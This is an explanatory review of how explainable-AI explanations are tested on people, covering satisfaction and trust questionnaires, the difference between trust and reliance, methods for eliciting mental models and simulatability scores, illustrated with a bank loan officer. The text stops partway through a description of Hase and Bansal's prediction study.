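# Measuring AI explanations with people: satisfaction, understanding, trust and task performance

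## What it means to test an explanation on people

Explainable AI is a field of research that aims to make AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by their results. In this field, an explanation is information about how an AI system works or why it produced a certain output. The need for explanations grew with machine learning, in which a system learns its own rules from data and even its developers often cannot say why an input led to an output. Researchers can check some properties of an explanation without involving other people, such as whether it agrees with what the system computes, but not whether it helps anyone. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, an account of a large American research effort, hold that judging an explanation requires experiments with people. Such experiments measure users' satisfaction,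 their understanding of the system, how well they do their task and whether they trust the system to the right degree.

### The loan officer and four kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank uses a model, a program that has learned from the records of past borrowers, to estimate whether new applicants will repay. The model marks one applicant as likely to default. A loan officer sees this prediction and some reasons for it, then decides whether to refuse the loan or overrule the model and grant it.

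A feature-importance explanation ranks the items in the applicant's record (the features) by how strongly each one pushed the output towards default. The officer might see a bar chart with "months since the last credit inquiry" at the top. Two methods for computing these rankings appear often in the literature. LIME fits a simple linear formula that imitates the model for applications close to the one in question, and uses the formula's weights as the explanation. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory to estimate how much adding a feature changes the output, on average, over all the combinations of other features.

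A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the record that would have reversed the output. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) gives the example of a screen that lists three factors a refused loan applicant has to improve, including the average age of her accounts, which would have to rise from 73 to 80 months. The screen also names the factor to improve first, the time since her latest credit inquiry, so it mixes a counterfactual with feature importance. A loan officer can use the two account ages to see how close the applicant came to approval. The applicant can also read them as advice, but she can do little except wait for her accounts to age.

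Explanations by similar example show earlier cases alongside the present one. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which introduced an IBM toolkit of explanation methods, recommends this kind for loan officers, who can check a recommendation against applicants with similar records and the same outcome. In a credit study that *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) covers, the method picked two representative cases, but the domain experts wanted three or four. Their preference doesn't show whether an officer decides any better with four cases than with two.

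Free text is the newest of these forms. The bank could ask a language model, a system that generates text, to write a paragraph on why the application looks risky, and the result might read like a colleague's memo. But the paragraph may have little to do with what produced the default mark. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), the report of a seminar at the German computer-science centre Dagstuhl, includes a talk by Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI, who treats an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid and accepts that the argument need not reflect what the model did. Other participants wanted researchers to check fidelity, how closely an explanation reflects the model's actual decision process, before running any study with users. The disagreement matters for testing because an officer who finds the paragraph convincing may have learned a good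 deal about credit risk but nothing about when the model goes wrong.

### From explanation to reliance

Most studies with people assume some version of a sequence set out in *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller, Klein and colleagues, 2023). The officer first receives some instruction, from which she forms a mental model, her understanding of how the system works, what it will do and where it fails. As she works with the system, the explanations that accompany its outputs refine this mental model. A better mental model should improve her performance and make her trust and reliance appropriate. For example, she might notice over twenty applications that recent credit inquiries weigh heavily, conclude that the system will misjudge people who have only been comparing mortgage offers, and overrule it for them while following it elsewhere.

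Hoffman and colleagues drew the diagram to mark where a researcher has to measure something, and they call it "deficient for a variety of reasons" as a psychological or cognitive model. A later diagram in the same article drops the fixed stages. People come back to an explanation several times, tell themselves a story about how the system works and test whether the story is plausible, and some users are never curious. One link can also fail while the others hold. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1988 experiment on a simulated industrial process, in which operators could control the process well while their understanding of it was limited or even incorrect. Good performance is therefore weak evidence of a good mental model, and a study that measures one link has not measured the next.

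A good result from an officer with explanations also doesn't show that the explanations produced it. Gunning and Aha describe four conditions that evaluators planned to compare: the system with explanations for every output, the same system with none, the same system with partial explanations, and a state-of-the-art system that cannot produce explanations. The last condition matters because builders sometimes change the model to make it explainable. If the explainable model is less accurate, users could benefit from its explanations and still do worse than they would have with the opaque one.

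### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

The chain ends with trust and reliance, which people treat as the same thing in everyday speech. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automated machinery, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. The loan officer is vulnerable if she has to answer for loans that go bad. Reliance is a behavior, in this case whether she follows the model's advice.

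Lee and See borrow from social psychology the idea that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances permit. Trust therefore guides reliance without fully determining it. An operator may trust a machine and still leave it off because she has no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Her workload and her confidence in her own skill also affect whether she relies on it. Conversely, a bank officer who thinks poorly of a model may follow it anyway if she has to fill in a form each time she departs from it. Researchers who inferred her trust from her decisions would then overestimate it, and those who inferred her reliance from a trust questionnaire would underestimate it.

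Trust and reliance can each be too high or too low. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See add the idea of resolution, which is how precisely trust tracks differences in capability. If the model were much worse for self-employed applicants and the officer's trust hardly dropped for them, the resolution of her trust would be poor even if her trust were about right on average. Reliance is appropriate when she follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Rejecting right advice is under-reliance, as when operators in some paper mills turned down automated controllers. Researchers who study AI advice summarize such cases with ratios such as relative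 AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR).

All of this assumes that somebody knows which advice was right, which is a problem in lending. As the Dagstuhl participants point out, nobody ever learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. An experimenter can use old loans that the bank granted, but that sample leaves out the people the bank turned away.

### How researchers judge a questionnaire

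Researchers can observe behaviour directly, but they usually have to ask people about their attitudes. Typically, users rate statements such as "I am confident in the tool" from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Psychologists have standard ways to test whether the resulting score measures the attitude.

Internal consistency is the extent to which the answers to the different statements move together. The common index is Cronbach's alpha. For a questionnaire with k statements,

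α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single statements / variance of the total score).

If the answers are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the variances of the single statements, and alpha is zero. If officers who rate one statement highly also rate the others highly, the totals vary much more and alpha approaches 1. Many researchers want at least 0.7. A weakness of alpha is that it rises with the number of statements. Eight equally variable statements with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of about 0.77, and sixteen with the same average correlation give about 0.87, although they are no more closely related.

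Factor structure concerns how many things the statements measure. Factor analysis estimates how many underlying dimensions would account for the correlations among the answers. Suppose the officers' answers about the model's accuracy form one cluster and their answers about the clarity of its reasons form another. A single average would then give the same middling score to an officer who finds the reasons clear but the model inaccurate and to one who finds the model accurate but the reasons unclear.

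Construct validity means that a questionnaire measures the thing it is named after. A high alpha and a single factor don't establish this, since eight statements about how pleasant a screen looks could have both and still be labeled a "trust scale". The evidence for construct validity is indirect: the statements should cover the concept and little else, and the scores should agree more with other measures of the same thing than with measures of different things. The Dagstuhl participants questioned the trust questionnaire by Hoffman and colleagues on these grounds, writing that it tends to include concepts other than trust. Consistency is also easy to mistake for validity. Hoffman and colleagues give high alphas as the outcome of "validity analysis" on earlier trust scales, though they add that proper validation of scales for explainable AI would be valuable.

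A questionnaire has criterion validity if its scores correlate with an outside measure that they should correlate with. For a trust questionnaire the obvious measure is behaviour, so officers with higher scores should follow the model more often. On Lee and See's account the correlation should be real but imperfect, because many other factors affect whether people act on their trust. A weak correlation is therefore hard to interpret. The questionnaire may be bad, or it may be a good measure of an attitude that circumstances kept officers from acting on.

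### Where to run the test

Studies also differ in how closely they resemble the system's intended use. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation has real experts do the real task, or a shortened version of it, as when loan officers decide on loans. Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often lay people, a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one, such as predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal proxy for quality, such as the number of rules in a model. Preferably, earlier human studies have supported the proxy.

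A contest in consumer lending shows why the choice of test matters. The credit-scoring company FICO invited teams to predict who would repay a home-equity loan and to explain their models. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021), the follow-up to the IBM toolkit paper, describes how FICO scored the entries. Data scientists who knew the field saw the explanations without the model's outputs and had to predict those outputs, with 70% of the score for accuracy and 30% for speed. This is a test of simulatability, how well a person can predict a model's output. The IBM entry took first place for the highest score with a model of just two rules, each with three conditions, which was right about 72% of the time, compared with roughly 74% for the best models. The result shows that people could quickly work out what a very small model would do. Nobody in the test decided on a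 loan, so it doesn't show whether the two rules would help a loan officer make better decisions.

### How the field came to this point

The developers of expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s were already concerned with explanation. These systems reasoned with hand-written rules, and MYCIN, a research prototype for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Developers of early medical systems had good reason to offer such lists, because doctors would not accept a diagnosis on faith. Gunning and Aha judge that these systems still fell short of what users needed, since a summary of a program's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. Neural networks have no hand-written rules to list, and their success reopened the problem. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme on explainable AI. Work began in May 2017 with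 eleven teams that built systems and one, led from Hoffman's institute in Florida, that supplied the psychology and the measures. While the programme was running, Hoffman (2019) complained in a set of slides, *Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI*, that the field had forgotten what it had learned about explanation from expert systems and tutoring programs. The programme ended in 2021, and its measures spread beyond it but did not become a standard. At the Dagstuhl seminar in the spring of 2025, Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth reported that a review still in progress had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations in 160 publications. In a talk on why so many studies measure explanations wrongly, Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow said that many never involve people and that the field still lacks consistent human-centred measures.

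### Five views and four disputes

Five views of what to measure lie behind that complaint. Some researchers would use questionnaires to ask the loan officer about her satisfaction and trust. Others would test her understanding, for instance by having her predict the model's output for the next applicant. A third group would measure her reliance by counting how often she follows the advice when it is right and when it is wrong. A fourth cares most about the work itself and would test whether she and the model together make better lending decisions than either would alone. A fifth holds that researchers cannot choose a measure before knowing who needs the explanation and for what, because the officer, the refused applicant and the bank's regulator have different questions.

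Many studies combine several of these, and the people who hold the different views would accept most of each other's data. They part on four questions:

- Do the questionnaires measure what their names claim?
- Do ratings of trust and satisfaction predict what people do?
- Do results with lay participants hold for clinicians and other experts?
- Do results from a single session hold over months of real use?

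## The case for asking users: checklists, satisfaction scales and trust questionnaires

A loan officer and a refused applicant can read the same sentence about recent credit inquiries and get different things from it. The officer learns why the model marked the application as risky. The applicant wants to know what to do before she applies again, and the sentence may not help her. Hoffman and colleagues base their case for questionnaires on this difference. In *Measures for explainable AI*, they argue that "being an explanation" is an interaction between a statement and a person with certain needs, goals and prior knowledge, not a property of the statement alone. If they are right, researchers can't tell whether a text explains anything from the text alone and have to ask the people who received it.

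Hoffman and colleagues show how much the needs vary by listing ten questions that lead people to seek an explanation and pairing each with what the person hopes to gain. Someone who asks what the system just did wants to understand a single decision, but someone who asks what to do when it gets a case wrong wants to avoid mistakes, and a good explanation of that one decision may not help her.

Research on how much detail people want gives the argument some support. Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues, in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, contrast an automatic metric that penalizes every rule in an explanation with an experiment in which people preferred complex explanations that named several causes. But *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, a 2018 review, covers an experiment in which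 users became less satisfied as explanations grew more complex. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), participants rated the complexity of 30 counterfactual scenarios from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex). The most satisfying scenarios clustered near zero, and the least satisfying were more often at either extreme. Wachowiak and colleagues conclude that the right amount of complexity depends on the domain and the context. A developer who assumes that shorter is better will therefore sometimes be wrong, and can find out by asking the system's users.

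Lee and See define trust as an attitude, so Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) argue in *To Trust or Distrust AI* that a study which records only reliance doesn't measure trust. Researchers have also tried to infer attitudes from signs such as facial expressions. Wachowiak and colleagues think these signs could be useful in long studies where repeated questions would annoy people, but they point out that answers to questions are much easier to interpret. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires.

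Advocates of self-report want explanations to raise trust and satisfaction only where the increase is justified, as *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) recommends. If the officer learns from an explanation that the model got a case right for a bad reason, her trust should fall, and a good questionnaire will record the drop.

### Explanation goodness and explanation satisfaction

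Hoffman and colleagues distinguish explanation goodness from explanation satisfaction. Researchers judge goodness before use, from the properties of the explanation. Satisfaction is how far users feel, after use, that they sufficiently understand the system. The first version of the measures, *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), defined satisfaction without the word "sufficiently". The addition fits the argument about needs, since an understanding sufficient for a loan officer would be too little for an engineer who has to repair the model.

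A checklist of seven yes-or-no statements assesses the goodness of an explanation. In a proper experiment, researchers who did not build the system complete it. Developers can also use it while writing their explanations. To measure satisfaction, users rate seven statements on a five-point scale after working with the system. These statements cover understandability, a feeling of satisfaction, sufficient detail, completeness, usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness, which are attributes drawn from Muir's research on trust in machines and Cahour and Forzy's 2009 study of cruise control.

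Put side by side, in paraphrase, the two instruments look like this:

| Subject | Goodness checklist (researcher, yes or no) | Satisfaction scale (user, five points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the tool works | The explanation helps me understand it | I know it from the explanation |
| Satisfaction | The explanation is satisfying | The explanation is satisfying |
| Detail | There is enough of it | There is enough of it |
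| Completeness | The explanation is complete enough | The explanation seems complete |
| Use of the tool | I can act on the explanation | The explanation tells me how to use the tool |
| Accuracy | I learn how accurate or reliable the tool is | I learn how accurate the tool is |
| Trustworthiness | I learn how far the tool deserves trust | (no item) |
| Goals | (no item) | The explanation is useful for my goals |

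Six of the seven items match between the checklist and the satisfaction scale. Hoffman and colleagues concede that the two are very similar, but defend the overlap because different people answer them at different times. The defence has some merit, because if both groups judge the same things, a team can find out where the researchers misjudged the users. But the checklist fits poorly with the idea that explanation is an interaction. Its statements are in the first person, and one of them is about whether the explanation is satisfying. A researcher who has no loan to decide on must therefore report their own satisfaction, which is supposed to depend on the needs of someone who does. Wachowiak and colleagues suspect that such answers only crudely approximate an explanation's real quality. The checklist is probably most useful for catching bad explanations before participants see them.

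The satisfaction scale has no item on trustworthiness, although trustworthiness is one of the attributes Hoffman and colleagues took from the literature. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, count eight items in the scale, so one may have dropped out between versions. Researchers who compare scores across studies should check which version each study used and which way its numbers run. The 2023 article describes the satisfaction scale as running from 1 to 5 and the trust scale as running from 5 to 1, but lists the answers to both from strong agreement to strong disagreement. Taken literally, a very satisfied user scores 1 and a very trusting user scores 5. This may be a slip, but readers can't interpret "a mean satisfaction of 2.1" unless the study says what the ends of the scale mean.

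### The curiosity checklist

If an explanation has to meet a need, researchers should also record the need. Hoffman and colleagues found that existing curiosity questionnaires treat curiosity as a lasting trait, with statements about liking to discover new places. Researchers can learn little from a score on such a questionnaire about why an officer clicked on "explain" for one applicant.

Their own checklist has one question, why the user has asked for an explanation, and six possible reasons. Users tick all that apply: to know what the AI just did, to check that they understand it correctly, to know what it will do next, to know why it didn't make a different decision, to know what it would have done if something had been different, and to find out what they missed when its behaviour surprised them. Researchers can present the question every time a participant requests an explanation.

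The answers show which parts of the system need explaining, not how good an explanation is. A program could use them to choose what to present, for instance a counterfactual for a user who ticked the fifth reason. The number of reasons ticked can also serve in later analysis as a measure of how curious the person was. If a user ticks "surprised", the researcher can ask what they had expected, and Hoffman and colleagues regard this follow-up as part of using the instrument properly.

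Another reason to monitor curiosity is that explanations can suppress it. Too much detail overwhelms people, an interface may leave no room for questions, and some users feel embarrassed by how little they know. An officer who stops asking for explanations after the tenth applicant may have understood the model or given up on it.

### Two trust questionnaires

A trust questionnaire needs at least two questions, whether users trust the machine's outputs and whether they would follow its advice. A 2003 scale by Adams and colleagues has only these two. Hoffman and colleagues wanted more, so they selected the items from older scales that suited explainable AI. Much of the older material did not. For example, one scale came from an experiment with a fictitious detector of camouflaged soldiers in aerial photographs, and participants had to guess how many errors they would make in 200 trials.

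On the trust scale, users rate how strongly they agree with eight statements: they are confident in the tool and feel it works well; its outputs are predictable; it is reliable enough to count on every time; they feel safe relying on it for right answers; it works quickly; they are wary of it; it does the task better than a human novice; and they like using it for decisions. Most of the items derive from Cahour and Forzy. The item on wariness comes from two earlier trust scales, the comparison with a novice from Schaefer's scale for robots, and the last item from the Madsen-Gregor scale of trust between humans and machines. Agreement with the wariness item indicates less trust, so on a scale where 5 means strong agreement, a researcher who wants one total has to subtract that rating from 6.

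Hoffman and colleagues present the scale as a measure of users' trust in machine-generated explanations, but all eight items are about the tool and none mentions an explanation. The item on reliability also includes the idea that the tool is correct all the time. A loan officer who knows that her model is right about three times in four should disagree with that item, so the best-informed user can't get the top score. The ideal score depends on the system, and the highest score isn't necessarily the best result.

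The most widely used trust questionnaire in research on people and AI was built from people's judgments about words related to trust. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) objected that earlier questionnaires were based on their makers' theories of trust. They first asked seven students of linguistics or English to describe trust and sort a list of words. Then 120 people rated how closely each of 96 words was related to trust or to distrust. Finally, 30 people each judged the similarity of all 435 pairs of 30 of the words. Jian and colleagues grouped the words by similarity and wrote twelve statements from the groups. A journal version followed in 2000, and researchers now call the questionnaire the Trust between People and Automation scale.

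The first five statements express distrust: the system is deceptive or underhand, its actions will do harm, and the user is suspicious or wary of it. The other seven express trust, and cover the system's security, integrity, dependability and reliability, and the user's confidence in it, trust in it and familiarity with it. Users rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

Researchers score it in two ways, as Scharowski and colleagues describe. One method reverses the five distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and averages all twelve ratings into a single trust score. The other leaves the ratings as they are and reports separate means for distrust and trust. An officer who has no opinion and answers 4 throughout gets a single score of 4 with the first method and 4 on both means with the second. A colleague finds the model dependable but suspects that it treats self-employed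 applicants unfairly. She gives 6 to all five distrust statements, 6 to three of the trust statements and 5 to the other four. With the distrust ratings reversed, her total is 10 + 38 = 48, and her single score is 48/12 = 4, the same as the first officer's. Only the second method distinguishes the two officers, because it gives the colleague 5.4 for trust and 6 for distrust.

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites because, across the words they studied, average ratings for trust in machines correlated at about −0.95 with average ratings for distrust. This correlation between words shows that people place "loyalty", for example, close to trust and far from distrust. It doesn't show that a person can't feel both towards the same system. Scharowski and colleagues, who tested the questionnaire on AI, recommend separate scores for trust and distrust.

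### Does trust have one right level?

Mixed feelings like the officer's are also central to Hoffman's objection to the usual talk of calibrated trust. He and his colleagues read the metaphor as treating trust as a single state that develops towards one stable, ideal value. In their view, some people accept a computer's claims because they come from a computer, while others want evidence first. Negative trust takes several forms, including mistrust and distrust. Trust can collapse quickly under time pressure, after a conspicuous fault or when a system raises too many false alarms, and it is hard to restore. Above all, a person always has some mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust. She may trust a system for one task and mistrust it for another, which they believe is the norm in complex work.

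This objection applies more strongly to giving a trust questionnaire once, at the end, and reporting one number than to calibration, the principle that trust should match trustworthiness. Lee and See's concept of resolution already allows trust to differ from one kind of applicant to another. Hoffman and colleagues also keep appropriate trust as a goal, since their distinction between justified and unjustified trust still compares an attitude with how trustworthy the system is.

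They say that no existing trust scale, including their own, treats trust as a process, and that researchers have typically measured it once, after the experimental tasks. They propose presenting selected items after single trials or blocks of trials, and the full scale part way through and again at the end. But repeated measurement burdens participants. With twenty loan applications, the full eight-item scale after each one would mean 160 ratings. One item after each application and the full scale twice would mean 36, which is bearable, although a single item can't cover everything in the full scale.

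### The System Causability Scale

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, were interested in whether an explanation helps a doctor understand causes. They distinguish explainability, the technical task of highlighting the parts of a model that contributed to a result, from causability, the extent to which an explanation gives a particular user causal understanding with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a particular context. Holzinger had argued a year earlier, in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, that the field needs measures of causability to ensure the quality of explanations, just as measures of usability ensure the quality of use.

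The model for the new questionnaire was the System Usability Scale, ten short statements that John Brooke devised in 1986 at the Digital Equipment Corporation. The System Causability Scale also has ten statements, rated from 1 to 5. Users judge whether

- the data contained the relevant known causal factors in enough detail,
- they understood the explanations in the context of their work,
- they could change the level of detail,
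- they managed without support,
- the explanations helped them understand causality,
- they could combine the explanations with what they already knew,
- the explanations were free of inconsistencies,
- most people would learn to understand them quickly,
- they needed no further references, such as medical guidelines,
- the explanations came promptly and efficiently.

The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. Holzinger and colleagues illustrate it with one doctor from the Ottawa Hospital, who rated the Framingham Risk Tool, a long-established formula that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from factors such as age, cholesterol and blood pressure. The doctor's ratings were 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3, 5, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 43 and give a score of 0.86.

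That figure isn't a percentage, because the lowest possible score is 0.2 (ten ratings of 1 add up to 10 out of a possible 50). A user who is neutral about everything gets 0.6. Rescaled to start at zero, the doctor's score would be 33/40, or about 0.83. The total also hides an odd pair of answers. The doctor was neutral on whether the data covered the relevant causal factors, yet fully agreed that the explanations aided causal understanding. Agreement with any of the ten statements raises the score, so someone who fully agrees with everything out of politeness produces a perfect 1.0. Brooke's usability scale guards against this by mixing favourable and unfavourable statements. Holzinger and colleagues concede that the answers only have a rank order, and that the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" may not equal the next one, which makes sums and averages questionable.

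No one knows, either, whether 0.86 is a good score on the causability scale. Researchers count a score above 68 on the usability scale as above average, based on decades of use, but the causability scale had no such record when it was introduced. Hoffman and colleagues point out more generally that a measure doesn't come with a threshold, so someone has to decide as a matter of policy how much is enough for the purpose.

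*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* used questionnaire answers to guide interviews instead of relying on the total score. Domain experts filled in an adapted questionnaire after each round of work with an artificial agent, and interviewers chose detailed follow-up questions based on their answers. An expert who gave a 2 for consistency could then say which explanations had contradicted each other.

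### Rating a whole conversation

None of these scales measures the quality of a whole conversation in which the user asks follow-up questions. Wijekoon and colleagues describe a loan applicant who asks why she was refused and learns that her latest credit inquiry was too recent. She asks what else would help, and learns that her consolidated risk marker is 77 and should be above 88. She then asks how the bank calculates that marker, and what someone in a similar position did to get approval. Each answer might earn a good rating while the conversation as a whole goes badly, perhaps because the answers contradict one another or come in a confusing order. Wijekoon and colleagues call a lone answer a single-shot explanation and the whole exchange a multi-shot one, and they built the Experience Quality (XEQ) scale to evaluate multi-shot explanations.

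They began with the 33 items of Hoffman's and Holzinger's instruments and wrote seven more about interaction. After they had merged duplicates, 32 remained. Thirteen experts in explainable AI rated these for relevance, and 18 survived. The items fall under four dimensions:

- Learning, how far the experience develops knowledge or competence. Its items include whether the information was clear and whether the user now understands better how the system works.
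- Utility, what the experience contributes to completing the task, for instance whether it led to better-informed decisions.
- Fulfilment, how far the experience meets the goals the user had for the explanation. One item is whether all her needs for explanation got an answer.
- Engagement, the quality of the interaction, covered by items on consistency, promptness and whether the exchange progressed sensibly.

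Each item earns 1 to 5 points, so totals run from 18 to 90, and a neutral answer to everything gives 54. To test whether the scale separates good designs from poor ones, Wijekoon and colleagues wrote two versions of a course adviser for students and two of a system for welfare applicants. They made one of each deliberately poor, with little variety and explanations that didn't fit the user's question or knowledge. The good versions averaged about 71 and the poor ones about 58. Even the poor versions scored above neutral, so a team that tested only one design and got 58 might well have been satisfied with it.

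Only three of the 18 items concern engagement, which is few for a scale meant to capture interaction. One of the learning items is whether the experience helped the user build trust in the system, and agreement always raises the score. A conversation that rightly made an applicant doubt a bad model would therefore score lower, which goes against the principle that trust should rise only where the system deserves it. "Multi-shot" means several exchanges that the user rates together afterwards, not months of use.

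Conversations also fail when the user doesn't know what a word refers to. The applicant had to ask what a consolidated risk marker was, and a less confident person might have kept quiet. *The feature understandability scale for human-centred explainable AI* offers two questionnaires, one with eight items for numerical features and one with nine for categorical features. Users rate how well they understand each input feature, and developers can use the scores to decide which features to avoid or define.

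### Satisfied users who misunderstand

The most direct limit on satisfaction ratings is that people may say they are satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed, a caveat Hoffman and colleagues add to the definition of satisfaction. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and that learners defend simple but misleading pictures with arguments that Hoffman and colleagues call "knowledge shields". Having people spell out their understanding can correct the overestimate.

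Suppose a loan officer wrongly believes that the model counts credit inquiries against applicants only when they are also behind on payments, and the twenty cases she has seen fit that belief. She will agree strongly that she knows how the tool works and that the explanation seemed complete. She will have no reason to open the curiosity checklist, because nothing has surprised her. The seven satisfaction items can't reveal her error, because they all depend on her own view of her understanding. To find it, a researcher would have to ask her what the model will do with an applicant who has six recent inquiries and a perfect payment record.

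## The case for testing understanding: mental models and prediction tasks

If a loan officer guesses whether a model will predict default for an applicant with six recent inquiries and a perfect payment record, a researcher can run the record through the model and see whether the officer was right. This is the main argument for testing understanding. Explanations exist to make people understand a system, and researchers can check what people believe about a system against the system itself. They have no comparable way to check a feeling of satisfaction.

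Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that an ideal explanation lets people infer how a model will process different inputs. They distinguish this from fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's decision process. In their extreme example, a complete list of a model's internal numbers has perfect fidelity, but nobody could use it to predict what the model will do with a new input.

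### Ways to draw out a mental model

Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they give people a task that brings it out. *Measures for explainable AI* lists eleven such tasks. Seven of them would look like this for the loan officer:

| Method | What the officer does | What it reveals | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think-aloud | Speaks her thoughts while she decides on applicants | Rich detail about her reasoning as it happens | Hours of transcribing and coding |
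| Retrospection | Describes her reasoning afterwards, perhaps over a video replay | Rich detail from an interview, a quick impression from a questionnaire | People overestimate their understanding, and interviews need coding |
| Self-explanation | Explains the model in her own words, as if teaching it | Her own account of causes | Coding, and the task itself teaches her |
| Diagramming | Draws the concepts and the links between them | A thorough picture with any kind of link | Time to draw |
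| Finding planted errors | Marks what is wrong in a faulty explanation | Beliefs that are wrong or too simple | Someone has to write the errors, and "knowledge shields" may hide the belief |
| Prediction | Says what the model will do with a test case, how sure she is and why | A quick view, with answers that are right or wrong | Careful choice of cases, and coding of the reasons |
| ShadowBox Lite | Lists what is good and bad about an explanation, then compares her list with an expert's | A quick view | It may miss much of the mental model |

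These methods differ in how well they would detect the officer's belief that inquiries count only against applicants who are behind on payments. She might never mention it while thinking aloud, because it fits every case she has seen. If asked to find planted errors, she might reveal it by marking a true statement about inquiries as a mistake. A prediction task exposes it immediately if one of the test cases has many inquiries and no missed payments. Twenty applicants picked at random might not include such a case, so Hoffman and colleagues ask for a clear rationale for the choice of cases. They also recommend asking for confidence and reasons, since anyone can get a yes-or-no prediction right by luck.

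Researchers can combine prediction tasks with questions about participants' reasoning. In one set of studies that Hoffman and colleagues review, participants watched replays of a strategy game between two software agents. The replay paused every few decisions, and participants predicted an agent's next action. After seeing what the agent did, they described the action and explained why they had or hadn't expected it. Each session gave researchers predictions to score and reasons that helped explain the wrong ones.

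People who explain something in their own words understand it better afterwards, so asking participants to explain a model can improve the understanding the task is meant to measure. If only the group with AI explanations does this self-explanation task, part of its advantage may come from the task rather than from the AI explanations, so both groups need to do it.

### From an account to a score

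A transcript or a diagram isn't yet a measurement. The usual next step is propositional analysis, in which a coder breaks the account into concepts, the relations between them and the propositions they form. The researcher then calculates what share of an expert's propositions the user reproduced:

completeness = propositions in both accounts / propositions in the expert's account

Hoffman and colleagues illustrate the coding with an expert's explanation of a car's cruise control, in which they count ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. They don't list all six, but this split gives the same total:

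1. A magnet sits on the drive shaft.
2. The control unit detects the shaft's rotation from the magnet.
3. The control unit calculates the car's speed.
4. The control unit controls an electric motor.
5. The motor connects to the accelerator linkage.
6. The cruise control adjusts the engine speed until it disengages.

In their example, a ShadowBox participant says the explanation is right that the unit has to know how fast the car is going and control the throttle or accelerator. The remark about speed matches proposition 3. The remark about the accelerator covers the combined effect of the steps in propositions 4 and 5 but leaves out the motor. A strict coder would therefore count one of the six propositions (17%), and a lenient coder three (50%). A study that reports such scores should also report how closely two coders agree.

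Completeness also doesn't account for mistakes. The same participant doubts that the cruise control detects the engine speed, something the expert never said it did, and this misreading doesn't lower the score. A second ratio, the share of the user's propositions that the expert would accept, would catch such errors. Neither ratio weights propositions by importance. A driver doesn't need to know about the magnet. A loan officer who knows little about her model except that it misjudges people shopping for a mortgage may know the most useful thing about it.

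### Simulatability as a formula

Prediction tasks can be scored without a human coder. Doshi-Velez and Kim described two versions, which researchers now call forward and counterfactual simulation. Here f(x) is the model's output on a case x, and p(x) is the output a person predicts.

In forward simulation, the person sees n cases and predicts the output for each:

forward simulatability = number of cases where p(x) = f(x) / n

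In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a case x, the model's output f(x) and perhaps an explanation of it. She then predicts the output for a changed case x′:

counterfactual simulatability = number of changed cases where p(x′) = f(x′) / n

The effect of the explanations is the difference between the scores with and without them. Suppose an officer predicts the model's output correctly for five of eight new applicants without explanations and six of eight after studying them. Her forward simulatability rises from 0.625 to 0.75, a gain of 0.125. The researcher then shows her eight applicants whom the model marked as likely to default and asks her what the model would predict if each had one recent inquiry instead of six. She gets four right without explanations and seven with them, a gain of 0.375. The explanations helped her more with "what if" questions than with new applicants.

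These scores can easily overstate how well a person understands the model. If a model is right about nine applicants in ten, a loan officer who knows nothing about the model but judges borrowers very well can score 0.9 by predicting what the borrowers will actually do. Explanations can also reveal the answer. A LIME explanation includes the model's estimated probability, so a person who sees the explanation for the test case can read off the output.

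### What people could predict

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked people to predict whether a neural network would call an excerpt from a film review positive, or whether it would put a person's income above $50,000. They explained some cases and tested people on others, so the explanations could not reveal the answers. The model was right on half of the test cases and wrong on the other half, so a participant who always gave the true answer would score only 50%. The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, who gave 2,166 answers.

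For the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its output on new cases. They went back to the same 16 examples, now with explanations, and predicted the same new cases again. Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME.
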